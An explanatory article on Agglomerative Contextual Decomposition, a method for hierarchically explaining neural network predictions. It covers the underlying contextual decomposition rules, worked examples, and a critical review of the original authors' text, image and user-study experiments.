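# Agglomerative Contextual Decomposition: hierarchical interpretations of neural network predictions

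## Scoring words and phrases, 2016 to early 2018

Agglomerative Contextual Decomposition (ACD) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It scores groups of input features, such as phrases in a sentence or patches of an image, and joins them step by step into a tree that shows how the prediction builds up. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) illustrates the method with the phrase "not very good". ACD first joins "very" and "good" into a phrase with a strongly positive score, then adds "not", which turns the score negative.

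The scores in that tree come from contextual decomposition (CD), a slightly older method motivated by dissatisfaction with explanations that score one word at a time.

### What it means to explain one prediction

A network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Murdoch (2019), in *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, distinguishes two kinds of interpretation for such a network. Dataset-level interpretation describes the general relationships the network has learned, such as which words tend to push reviews towards "positive". Prediction-level interpretation explains the network's output for a single review. ACD and the methods it drew on are prediction-level.

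Most of those methods give each input feature a number, called an attribution or importance score, that measures how much the feature contributed to the output. In text, a feature is usually a word, which the network receives as a vector of a few hundred numbers (its embedding). For a linear model, one can compute attributions by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. A deep network has no such coefficients, and the methods differ in what they use instead.

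Gradient times input gives feature xᵢ the score xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the network's output for the chosen class and the derivative is taken at the actual input. This takes little compute, but it can give a feature too little credit where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though raising it from 0 to 2 increased the output by 1.

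Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ (such as a black image, or zero vectors in place of the words) to the real input. The score for each feature is its average gradient times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). In the example, the average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so x receives the full score of 1. The scores always add up to the output at the real input minus the output at the baseline.

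Occlusion removes a feature, usually by setting it to zero, and records how far the output falls: S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0). Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied this to words in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, a method often called "leave one out". They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of movie-review sentences in which people labelled the sentiment of both phrases and whole sentences. Some words had negative scores because the network did better without them, such as "skip" in a favourable review that told readers to skip work to see the film. Occlusion can score phrases without modification by removing several words at once, though a sentence with words removed may be unlike anything in the training data.

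These three methods are more similar than they look. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that occlusion also amounts to the feature's value times an average gradient. The methods differ in where they take the gradient. Gradient times input takes it at a single point, integrated gradients averages it while all the features change together, and occlusion averages it while one feature changes and the rest stay fixed.

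Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that, among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the numbers sum to the prediction, absent features get zero, and a feature's number never drops when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Shapley values are hard to compute because M features have 2ᴹ subsets.

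Even well-founded methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley calculation credits half to each input. They concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". Both methods credit individual inputs for an effect that belongs to the pair.

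### Why "not good" defeats word scores

Negation is a common example of such an effect. Suppose a hypothetical sentiment network gives "good" alone a positive logit of 2, "not" alone −0.5, "not good" −1.5, and an empty sentence 0. Leave-one-out scores "good" at −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1, so "good" looks like a negative word. The Shapley values are more sensible, 0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not", and they sum to the phrase's logit of −1.5. But a much simpler network with no negation mechanism, which just added 0.5 for every "good" and −2 for every "not", would get the same Shapley values for this phrase.

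The two networks differ in their interaction, which is the score of a combined group minus the sum of the scores of its parts. The interaction is −1.5 − (2 − 0.5) = −3 in the first network and zero in the second. A list with one number per word cannot show this, because that also requires a score for the phrase and a way of scoring "good" that does not already include the effect of "not".

### Contextual decomposition

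Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced CD in January 2018 to supply such scores for the long short-term memory network (LSTM), at the time a standard tool for language. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and carries two vectors forward: a cell state c, which serves as its memory, and a hidden state h, which it passes to the next step and finally to the output. At each word it computes three gates, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, from the current word and the previous hidden state. It also computes a candidate update g. The updates are:

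cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. The forget gate f scales down the old memory, the input gate i scales the new material, and the output gate o controls how much of the memory passes into h. After the last word, a matrix W turns h into logits.

To use CD one picks a phrase and runs the network as usual, but keeps every state in two parts:

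h = β + γ

Beta (β) holds what comes from the phrase alone, and gamma (γ) holds everything that involves other words, even partly. The same split applies to the cell state. At the end of the sentence, the logits equal Wβ + Wγ, and Wβ is the phrase's score. Since this score enters the final probability calculation as a term in a sum, one can read it like a coefficient in logistic regression.

The gates are what make the split possible, because a product is where a phrase and its context can affect one another. Write the input gate as i = iᵦ + iᵧ, a part from the phrase and a part from the context, and do the same for g. Multiplying out gives

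i ⊙ g = iᵦ ⊙ gᵦ + iᵦ ⊙ gᵧ + iᵧ ⊙ gᵦ + iᵧ ⊙ gᵧ

The first term comes from the phrase alone and goes into β. The two middle terms mix phrase and context, the last comes from context alone, and all three go into γ. For a single entry with i = 0.3 + 0.2 and g = 0.5 − 0.4, the product is 0.05. The four terms are 0.15, −0.12, 0.10 and −0.08, so β receives 0.15 and γ receives −0.10.

The forget gate works the same way. The phrase's share of the old memory stays in β to the extent that the phrase determines the gate's value, and moves to γ to the extent that context does. Gates also contain a constant bias. The product of a bias and a phrase term counts towards β, while the product of two biases goes to γ. Murdoch and colleagues left the output gate whole because they found that splitting it brought no improvement, so the full gate, including the contribution from context, multiplies both β and γ.

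All of this assumes that a gate can be divided into parts, but a gate applies a squashing function to a sum, and tanh(y₁ + y₂) does not equal tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₂). *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017) had addressed a version of this problem with CD's forerunner, cell decomposition, which scores single words. It traces each word's contribution to the final cell state, after all the later forget gates have acted on it, and credits the word with the change in tanh when its contribution is added to those of the words before it. The scores were informative enough that a simple pattern matcher built from them got 74.3% right on a question-answering task about films, compared with 80.1% for the LSTM itself.

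Words come in an order, so cell decomposition could add them up in that order. The summands inside a gate (the current word, the two parts of the previous state, the bias) have none. CD therefore averages over all orders. With two summands the share of the first is

L(y₁) = ½ [(tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)) + (tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂))]

For example, when y₁ = y₂ = 1, adding y₁ first raises the tanh output from 0 to 0.762, and adding it second raises the output from 0.762 to 0.964, an increase of 0.202. The contribution of y₁ is the average of the two increases, about 0.482. By symmetry y₂ receives the same, and together they make tanh(2), about 0.964. Averaging over orders is the Shapley method, applied here to one activation at a time, which takes far less computation than applying it to the whole network. No gate has more than four summands, so there are at most 24 orders to average. Results improved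 when Murdoch and colleagues kept only the orders in which the bias came first.

### How well the scores did

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on two LSTMs, one trained on SST (87.2% accuracy) and one on Yelp reviews (95.4%). They compared it with four methods. Three of these score only words, so for phrases they summed the scores of the words inside. Two of the tests gave a figure for each method:

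| Method | Word scores, SST (correlation) | Word scores, Yelp (correlation) | Positive and negative phrases, SST (separation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

The two correlation columns compare each method's word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression trained on the same task. The reasoning was that people generally trust such coefficients when the regression predicts well, and on SST its accuracy was 83.2%. CD had the highest correlation on SST by a small margin, but cell decomposition had a higher one on Yelp, 0.560 against CD's 0.520. The Yelp figures cover only reviews of up to 40 words, though the average review has 160, and exclude about 6% of the sample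 because integrated gradients failed numerically on it.

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, call comparison with a linear model inadequate for an LSTM, because the linear model ignores word order and context and the LSTM can use both. A method could score perfectly by reproducing a model that has no interactions. The correlations are probably best treated as a sanity check on CD's word scores, and a lead of 0.03 over integrated gradients doesn't mean much.

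The phrase tests are more relevant to CD's purpose. In a Yelp review containing "used to be my favorite", the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative, although its regression coefficient lies in the 93rd percentile. The surrounding phrase had affected the word's score, as in the "not good" arithmetic above. CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues also searched the Yelp data for phrases of at most five words that contain a part with the opposite sentiment. CD's scores for positive and negative parts had clearly separate distributions, while the earlier methods' scores had nearly identical ones.

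The separation column comes from a harder version of this test. It uses SST reviews in which a phrase covering between one and two thirds of the text has the opposite label to the whole review, such as one that first praises an actress and then complains about her choices. The column gives a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores for positive and negative phrases. It runs from 0 for no separation in the right direction to 1 for complete separation. CD reached 0.74. Integrated gradients, which nearly matched CD on single words, reached only 0.33 and gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. Cell decomposition tended to score negative phrases higher than positive ones.

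That gap is substantial, but the people who labelled SST phrases judged them without the rest of the sentence. Arras and colleagues warn that matching such labels can therefore mislead. If an LSTM treats a phrase differently inside a particular review, a faithful score should differ from the label.

For negation Murdoch and colleagues used the interaction directly. They searched SST for phrases of fewer than ten words in which a negation term such as "not" or "lacks" precedes something with a sentiment of its own, and computed

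interaction = CD(whole phrase) − CD(negation term) − CD(negated phrase)

"Isn't a bad film" should give a positive value and "isn't very interesting" a negative one. CD clearly separated the two groups, and both lay towards the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions in short phrases. This is good evidence that the LSTM had learned a negation mechanism and wasn't responding only to words with negative sentiment. Leave one out is the only other method that can produce an interaction, and its two groups overlapped noticeably around zero.

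### An approximate split, and two gaps

β may not isolate the phrase cleanly. Saphra and Lopez (2020), who built a measure of word interaction on top of CD in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, stress that the decomposition is only an approximation. In their language models, the sum of β and γ matched the true logits with an average relative error below 0.00001. Their concern is that CD may inaccurately divide the credit between the phrase and its interactions with the context, and they point out that changing the words outside the phrase might change β.

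Under the averaging rule, a phrase's score already depends on its context. A phrase input of 1 receives 0.482 when the context input is also 1, and 0.762 when the context input is 0. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) describes the CD score as the contribution "solely" from the phrase, which is the method's aim but overstates what the arithmetic achieves. Later critics objected to this dependence on context.

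In early 2018, nobody could yet apply CD to image classifiers built from other kinds of layer, because Murdoch and colleagues had worked out rules only for the operations inside an LSTM. CD also included no method for choosing which phrases to score, so users had to choose them themselves. A 20-word sentence contains 210 unbroken phrases, and the longest SST review, at 52 words, contains 1,378. CD needs a separate pass through the network for each one.

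## How ACD scores feature groups and builds a hierarchy, 2018 to 2019

Singh and colleagues addressed both gaps in June 2018. They wrote CD rules for the layers used in image classifiers and added a search that chooses which groups of features to score and arranges them in a tree.

### Splitting the layers of an image network

A network computes its logits through a chain of layers, g(x) = g_L(…g₂(g₁(x))), in which each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. Generalized CD passes two vectors, β and γ, through this chain instead of one. At the input, β₀ holds the features in the chosen group, with zeros everywhere else, and γ₀ holds the remaining features. Each kind of layer has a rule for computing (βᵢ, γᵢ) from (βᵢ₋₁, γᵢ₋₁), and the rule must keep βᵢ + γᵢ equal to the layer's true activation. The group's score is the value of β at the logit being explained.

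A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, a constant learned in training. A convolutional layer does the same with a small set of weights that it applies at every position in the image. The multiplication causes no difficulty, since W(β + γ) = Wβ + Wγ. The bias belongs to neither part, so CD divides it in proportion to the absolute size of the other two terms:

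βᵢ = Wβᵢ₋₁ + b · |Wβᵢ₋₁| / (|Wβᵢ₋₁| + |Wγᵢ₋₁|)

γᵢ = Wγᵢ₋₁ + b · |Wγᵢ₋₁| / (|Wβᵢ₋₁| + |Wγᵢ₋₁|)

For a unit with Wβ = 3, Wγ = −1 and b = 0.4, the group receives three quarters of the bias, so β becomes 3.3 and γ becomes −0.9, which add up to the unit's value of 2.4.

For a ReLU, the rule is

βᵢ = ReLU(βᵢ₋₁)

γᵢ = ReLU(βᵢ₋₁ + γᵢ₋₁) − ReLU(βᵢ₋₁)

At a ReLU, ACD calculates the group's contribution from β alone, then assigns the rest of the unit's output to the context. If β = 2 and γ = −3, the total is −1 and the unit outputs zero, but β stays at 2 and γ becomes −2. A group can therefore keep its score even when the rest of the input cancels its effect, so "good" can score as positive inside "not good".

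A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window. CD finds the position of that value in the ordinary run of the network and takes β and γ from there. Suppose a window has two positions, with values 2 + 1 = 3 and 0.5 + 3.5 = 4, where the first number in each sum is the group's part, β, and the second is γ. The second position has the larger value, so β is 0.5, even though the group contributed more at the first. CD applies dropout layers, which switch off random activations during training, to β and γ separately.

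When the group contains every feature, γ is zero at every layer and all the biases go to β. The score then equals the logit, so the top of a finished ACD tree shows the network's output.

### Why the LSTM rules did not carry over

A more direct extension would have kept the LSTM version's rule of averaging over orders. Godin and colleagues independently developed it in a 2018 paper on character-level language networks. Singh and colleagues tried it on VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The heat maps were noisy, and some scores were implausibly large in parts of the image that should have had no influence.

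They then split the bias between β and γ, which reduced the noise, and replaced the averaging with the ReLU rule above, which removed the extreme values. With both changes, the heat maps looked sensible and the scores were a reasonable size. This justification is fairly thin, since it rests on inspecting a handful of heat maps, and the changes made little difference on the smaller networks for SST and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits).

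The extreme values probably arise because averaging lets large parts of opposite sign remain after a ReLU. With β = −100 and γ = 101, the unit outputs 1, which averaging splits into −50 and 51. The new rule splits it into 0 and 1. Such pairs could build up over the many layers of a deep network.

### Comparison with occlusion and with the group alone

Simpler ways to score a group include occlusion, which removes the group, and what Singh and colleagues call build-up, which keeps the group and sets everything else to zero. They compared both with CD inside VGG-16, using one patch of an image, and found that the activations were similar in the early layers and diverged in the later ones.

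In a network with no biases and no max-pooling, CD and build-up give identical scores, because CD computes β by multiplying by W and applying the ReLU, as the network would if the group were the only input. In a network with biases, build-up adds the whole bias at every unit, while CD adds only a share of it. This difference can completely change the explanation, because a bias can act as a threshold.

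Here is an invented illustration, not a network from the literature. The inputs "not" and "good" are each 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent:

a = ReLU(good)

b = ReLU(good + not − 1)

logit = 2a − 3b

Unit b fires only when "not" and "good" are both present, because either word alone only brings the sum inside it to zero. "Good" by itself gets a logit of 2, and "not good" gets −1.

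The CD score of "good" in "not good" depends on β, the word's contribution to each unit. In unit a, the whole activation comes from "good", so β is 1. In unit b, each word contributes 1, and CD assigns each word half of the bias of −1, so β is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The ReLU leaves this unchanged. The score of "good" is therefore 2 × 1 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5. For "not", β is 0 in unit a and 0.5 in unit b, so its score is −1.5.

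| Group | CD | Group alone (build-up) | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| not | −1.5 | 0 | −3 |
| not good | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Interaction | 0 | −3 | 3 |

CD finds no interaction, although unit b responds only to the pair. CD splits the unit's threshold in half, so in its calculation each word half-activates a unit that neither word can activate alone. The two word scores equal the Shapley values, so in this network CD returns the kind of word list it was meant to improve on. Occlusion gives an interaction of the right size but the wrong sign, because it measures each word's effect with the other word still present.

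CD does find the negation in a second invented network, which has no biases:

a = ReLU(good − not)

b = ReLU(not)

logit = 2a − b

Here "not" suppresses "good" directly. In unit a, "good" has β = 1 and the context has γ = −1. The unit outputs 0, but the ReLU rule leaves β at 1, so "good" scores 2. "Not" scores −1, and the two words together score −1. The interaction is therefore −1 − (2 − 1) = −2.

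The older averaging rule would have missed this interaction. It scores "good" at 1 and "not" at −2, which sum to the logit of −1, so the interaction is zero. The same happens in any ReLU network when two groups make up the whole input, because averaging treats β and γ alike and their shares always add up to the output. In an LSTM, CD can find interactions in the products between gates. An ordinary ReLU network has no such products, so it matters that the new rule computes the group's share first. Singh and colleagues adopted the rule to get cleaner heat maps, but it also reveals some interactions that averaging misses.

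### Where context enters a score

In the first invented network, the score of "good" depends on whether "not" is present. When "not" is absent, "good" supplies all the input to unit b and is assigned the whole bias. β in that unit is then 1 − 1 = 0, and the score of "good" rises from 0.5 to 2. In the second network, "good" scores 2 with or without "not".

The difference comes from the bias. In networks built from the layers described above, context can affect β in only two places. The bias split depends on the size of Wγ, and the winning position in a max-pooling window depends on β + γ. The ReLU rule computes β without using γ. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* traces ACD's context dependence to the bias split and regards that dependence as a defect.

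LSTMs are probably a different case. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* describes ACD as applying the new rule to activation functions in general, but Singh and colleagues state it only for ReLU. In a later chapter, *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021), ACD developers Singh and Yu, writing with Ha, refer readers to the original CD paper for sigmoid and tanh, the activation functions in an LSTM. If ACD's text experiments used those older rules, the averaging would also have brought context into the scores.

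### Building the tree

With a score available for any group, ACD still has to decide which groups to show. It works upwards from single features:

1. Compute the CD score of every feature on its own and put the features in a priority queue, a list sorted so that the highest entries come off first.
2. Take the top groups off the queue and add them to the tree.
3. For each group just added, form candidates by attaching one neighbouring feature. For a phrase this is the word before or after it, and for an image patch it is any adjacent pixel.
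4. Give each candidate a priority, called the joining metric: the enlarged group's score minus the original group's score. Put the candidates in the queue.
5. Go back to step 2.

For sentiment, the procedure stops once it has selected all the words. For images, it runs for a fixed number of rounds, then merges the remaining patches one at a time by the same criterion. Singh and colleagues also smooth the image patches by filling in any pixels that a patch surrounds.

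Suppose CD gives "not very good" and its parts these invented scores: "not" −1.0, "very" 0.2, "good" 1.5, "not very" −0.9, "very good" 2.2, and the whole phrase −1.8. ACD takes "good" first because it has the highest score. The only word next to "good" is "very", so the only candidate is "very good", with a joining metric of 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.7. Once ACD adds "very good" to the tree, the whole phrase becomes a candidate, with a joining metric of −1.8 − 2.2 = −4.0.

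Where that −4.0 ranks depends on whether the queue uses signed or absolute values. The published pseudocode contains no absolute value, and the text uses the phrase "highest-scoring" group, which suggests signed ranking. But signed ranking puts a large negative change last, even though a reader would want to see that change in a negated phrase. The table shows both versions, taking one group at a time and skipping groups already in the tree. Priorities are in brackets.

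| Round | Signed ranking | Absolute ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | good (1.5) | good (1.5) |
| 2 | very good (0.7) | not (−1.0) |
| 3 | very (0.2) | very good (0.7) |
| 4 | not (−1.0) | not very good (−4.0) |
| 5 | not very (0.1) | |
| 6 | not very good (−0.9) | |

Absolute ranking directly produces the structure in the paper's illustration. Signed ranking also produces "not very", which overlaps with "very good". Two overlapping phrases cannot be separate branches of one tree, and the pseudocode has no step for resolving the conflict. Signed ranking also gives the whole phrase a different priority, −0.9, because ACD can reach it by adding "good" to "not very".

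The number of groups taken in each round is also unclear. It depends on a setting k, which Singh and colleagues fixed at 90 for text and 95 for images. They write that ACD selects all groups "within k% of the highest-scoring group", but their pseudocode calls a function named for the top k percentile, with the comment "top k elements". If k is a percentile, ACD would take the top two words of a 20-word sentence in the first round. The number taken under the "within k%" reading depends on the scores. In the example above, that phrase could mean every word with at least a tenth of the top score, which includes both "good" and "very", or every word with at least nine tenths of it, which includes only "good".

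The 2021 chapter repeats the "within k%" wording and again refers to the "highest" scores. The readme for the released code on GitHub doesn't explain the ranking or k. Anyone who reimplements ACD from the paper has to choose how to rank the scores and apply k, so two reasonable implementations could produce different trees from the same scores.

### Cost, and what the search can miss

A CD call takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass through the network. Text therefore needs little computation, even if the search scores every phrase in a sentence. Images need more, because at VGG-16's usual input size of 224 by 224, the first step alone would take 50,176 calls, one for each pixel. On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues therefore started from 14-by-14 superpixels, blocks of neighbouring pixels that they treated as single features, so the tree cannot show anything finer than a block.

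The search saves computation by being greedy: it extends the groups that look best at each step and never undoes a choice. If a group of features matters only as a whole and its parts score near zero, the search may reach it late or, on an image, never. Groups must also be contiguous, so in "not, by any standard, a good film", ACD cannot score "not" and "good" as a pair without the words between them. Similarly, if an image classifier relies on two separate objects, ACD can put them in one group only by joining their patches.

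The joining metric also captures more than interaction, because it subtracts the score of the original group but not the score of the added feature. In the example, adding "very" to "good" has a joining metric of 0.7, while the interaction is 2.2 − 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.5. Adding "not" to "very good" has a joining metric of −4.0 and an interaction of −1.8 − 2.2 + 1.0 = −3.0. In a purely additive network, where every interaction is zero, the joining metric would equal the added word's own score. ACD would still build a tree, favouring words with strong scores, but the order of the joins would not reflect how words combine.

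The 2021 chapter calls the joining metric a "CD interaction score", which obscures this difference. A reader can still work out the interaction between two parts if the tree shows each part's score and their combined score.

Each tree also explains the score of only one class. For a photograph that a network labels "puck", the tree for "puck" shows which patches support that label. Explaining why the network preferred "puck" to another label would take a second tree, in which the search might join different patches. With signed ranking, even a two-class sentiment model can produce two different trees. If the scores for "negative" are those for "positive" with the signs reversed, the "negative" tree for "not very good" starts from "not" instead of "good".

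The clustering steps don't depend on CD, and Singh and colleagues point out that the procedure works for any predictive model that has a way of scoring groups of features. According to the GitHub readme, users can switch to occlusion or build-up by replacing the function that gets the model's predictions. With build-up, the tree for the first invented network would have shown a clear negation, which it did not show with CD.

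CD itself depends more on the network's design, because each kind of layer needs its own rule. According to the readme, the code often works unchanged on networks made of common layers, such as the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, but users may need to write a function for custom layers. The Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry for the code, *Hierarchical neural-net interpretations (ACD)*, lists the last update as August 2021.

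## The authors' tests on text and images, 2018 to 2019

Singh and colleagues tried ACD on an LSTM trained on SST, a small convolutional network trained on MNIST digits, and VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They published worked examples, a survey of graduate students, and a test of how much the trees change when an attacker alters an image.

### The networks, and an odd accuracy figure

The paper reports the LSTM's accuracy on SST reviews as 86.2% in one passage and 85.8% in another. It reports the MNIST network's accuracy as 88.7% in the June 2018 version and 97.7% in the January 2019 version.

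Singh and colleagues report a top-1 accuracy of 42.8% for their pre-trained copy of VGG-16, meaning that the network's first choice was the correct label for 42.8% of photographs. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library, lists 71.6% for the standard weights of its version, *vgg16*. That figure assumes that the user resizes each photograph, crops it to the central 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the colours in a set way. Skipping one of these steps could lower the accuracy, but Singh and colleagues don't mention the gap. If image preparation was the cause, the ImageNet experiments applied ACD to a network that was receiving pictures unlike those it was trained on. ACD might still describe that network correctly, but the network's behaviour may not be typical of VGG-16.

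### A misread review

The main text example is a review complaining that a great ensemble cast can't lift a heartfelt film out of the familiar. The LSTM wrongly classified it as positive. The bottom row of the ACD tree shows the CD score of each word. Higher up, ACD identifies "this heartfelt enterprise out of the familiar" as a positive phrase, which becomes negative when "n't lift" is added before it. ACD also identifies "a great ensemble cast" as positive. Both the negative phrase and the positive one are scored as a human reader would score them. The LSTM's mistake appears when the two are joined and the combined score is positive.

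Singh and colleagues conclude that the LSTM had wrongly learned a positive interaction between the two phrases. The tree does narrow the error down to the last join, but a positive total isn't enough to establish an interaction. If the praise for the cast scored 1.5 and the complaint −1.0, addition alone would give 0.5. The LSTM may therefore have only added the phrases, without learning that the complaint overrides the praise. Telling these two errors apart requires the size of the interaction, but the published figure shows scores only as shades of blue and red.

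The paper also says that earlier methods could not have revealed this error. CD alone would give the two phrases the same scores as ACD does, so ACD's contribution here was to find the phrases.

To see whether such phrases make sense across many reviews, Singh and colleagues ran ACD on every sentence in SST's validation set. They averaged each phrase's score over the trees in which it appeared, as Singh and colleagues explain in the 2021 chapter, and listed the extremes for lengths from 1 to 15. Punctuation marks count towards the length. Some examples:

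| Length | Most positive | Most negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pleasurable; glorious | nowhere; grotesque |
| 3 | great fun . | bleak and desperate |
| 5 | a pretty amazing accomplishment . | ultimately a pointless endeavor . |
| 8 | presents it with an unforgettable visual panache . | a dull , ridiculous attempt at heart-tugging . |

The phrases all have the expected sentiment. This check is fairly easy to pass, because most of the phrases contain a word such as "amazing" or "pointless" that would also stand out in a list of single-word scores. A method that ignored interactions between words could produce a similar table.

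### The hockey puck

In the image example, VGG-16 correctly labels a photograph of a hockey player "puck". ACD starts from superpixels and grows several separate patches, including one on the puck and one on the player's skates. Each patch scores low for "puck" until those two merge, and then the score rises sharply. Singh and colleagues infer that the network uses skates as strong supporting evidence for a puck. They note that this is reasonable for ImageNet but might be unwanted elsewhere.

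A more direct test is to give a classifier hockey photographs with no puck in them. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this with later ImageNet classifiers in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, using 75 photographs in which two people had confirmed that no puck was visible. They report that all 75 were labelled "puck". This is partly because they kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had already labelled "puck". Their comparison of these photographs with test photographs from ImageNet's "puck" class is more informative. When shown one of each, the network gave the ImageNet photograph the higher "puck" probability only about 69% of the time.

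Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what a puck looks like. The puck is tiny, and cropping often removes it from the picture, while the players and the edge of the rink take up most of the space. ACD therefore seems to have found a real dataset bias but may have understated it. In the ACD example the puck has its own patch and the skates only support it, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues found that the network relied entirely on the surroundings. They didn't test VGG-16, so a difference between the networks may explain the mismatch.

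Models that combine images with language have a similar weakness. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) list goalie sticks and ice rinks among the misleading cues for "hockey puck". On everyday photographs, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when the most influential cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent.

### Can people pick the better network?

For the survey, Singh and colleagues recruited eleven UC Berkeley graduate students who had all taken a class in machine learning. The students compared ACD with integrated gradients, occlusion and CD without the tree.

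In the first task they had to say which of two networks was more accurate. One was the original network, and the other was a copy that Singh and colleagues had weakened by shuffling some of its weights:

| Network | Original accuracy | Weights shuffled | Weakened accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (SST) | 85.8% | 25% | 79.8% |
| Convolutional network (MNIST) | 88.7% (June 2018 version) | 25% | 79.6% |
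| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 42.8% | 0.8% | 32.3% |

Each question showed both networks' explanations for two inputs, one that only the original network got right and one that only the weakened network got right, so students couldn't just choose whichever network had the correct answer. Each student answered three questions for each combination of method and dataset, 36 in total. All four methods used the same inputs.

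On SST, students did better than chance only with ACD and CD. ACD's lead over integrated gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over CD was not. ACD and CD use the same scoring rule, so comparing them isolates the value of the hierarchy. The SST result is therefore better evidence for CD scores than for arranging them in a hierarchy.

On ImageNet, students beat chance only with ACD. The p-values for its lead over the other methods were between 0.07 and 0.15, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good. For SST, Singh and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in ACD's favour. If the ImageNet figures come from the same test, the more common two-sided version would double them. On MNIST, ACD did about as well as the other methods.

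The study was too small to settle much. Eleven students each answered three questions, giving 33 answers per method on each dataset. If the students were guessing, the standard error of their score would be about 9 percentage points. All the answers also concerned the same three pairs of inputs, so one unusually easy or confusing pair could have shifted a result considerably.

Singh and colleagues nevertheless state in the published abstract, without qualification, that ACD lets users identify the more accurate of two networks. The 2021 chapter repeats that ACD "substantially outperforms" the other methods on ImageNet but leaves out the p-values.

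Even a large, clear effect would not show that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect how the network reached its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a fake explanation system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model made its prediction. Similarly, if shuffling the weights in the ACD study makes explanations look messier, students could pick the tidier one and usually be right.

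### Which explanation do people trust?

In the second task, the students saw four explanations of the same prediction, one from each method, and ranked the explanations by how much each made them trust the network. They did this for three predictions per dataset. Ranks ran from 1 to 4, with 4 the best, so random ranking would average 2.5. ACD averaged 3.5 on ImageNet. It ranked significantly higher than every other method on both SST and ImageNet (p below 0.005), but on MNIST it ranked significantly higher than only occlusion.

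In the survey, Singh and colleagues asked students to give the most trustworthy explanation a 1, but in the published chart higher numbers are better. They presumably reversed the numbers before averaging them, though they don't say so in the paper.

These are the strongest statistics in the study, but they measure something of limited use. Every prediction in this task came from the original network and was correct, so the task couldn't test whether an explanation made people less trusting when a network was wrong, as a good one should. An explanation that made every prediction look convincing would have scored just as well. The students also couldn't have judged whether the explanations were faithful to the network's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who already knew how a model reasoned wouldn't need an explanation, so human ratings can only measure how plausible an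 explanation seems. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, for example when a judge relies on one to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend.

The format may also have mattered. For images, the ACD explanations included an extra row showing groups of pixels at several stages, and students may have preferred this fuller display whether or not its groups were the right ones.

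### Trees for altered digits

An adversarial attack slightly alters an input so that a network changes its prediction. Singh and colleagues tested whether ACD's trees for MNIST digits stay the same under such attacks. In their example, an attack changes the network's prediction for a handwritten 0 to 6, but the tree explaining "0" looks much the same before and after.

To measure this, they ranked the pixels of each image by the order in which they joined the tree, then computed the correlation between the rankings for the original and altered images. Each tree explains one class, so they averaged the correlations for two classes: the one the network predicted before the attack and the one it predicted afterwards. They repeated the procedure with occlusion scores in place of CD. Each figure below is an average over 100 randomly chosen predictions:

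| Attack | How it alters the image | ACD | Same clustering with occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Changes a few influential pixels | 0.762 | 0.259 |
| DeepFool | Steps repeatedly towards the nearest change of label | 0.694 | 0.202 |
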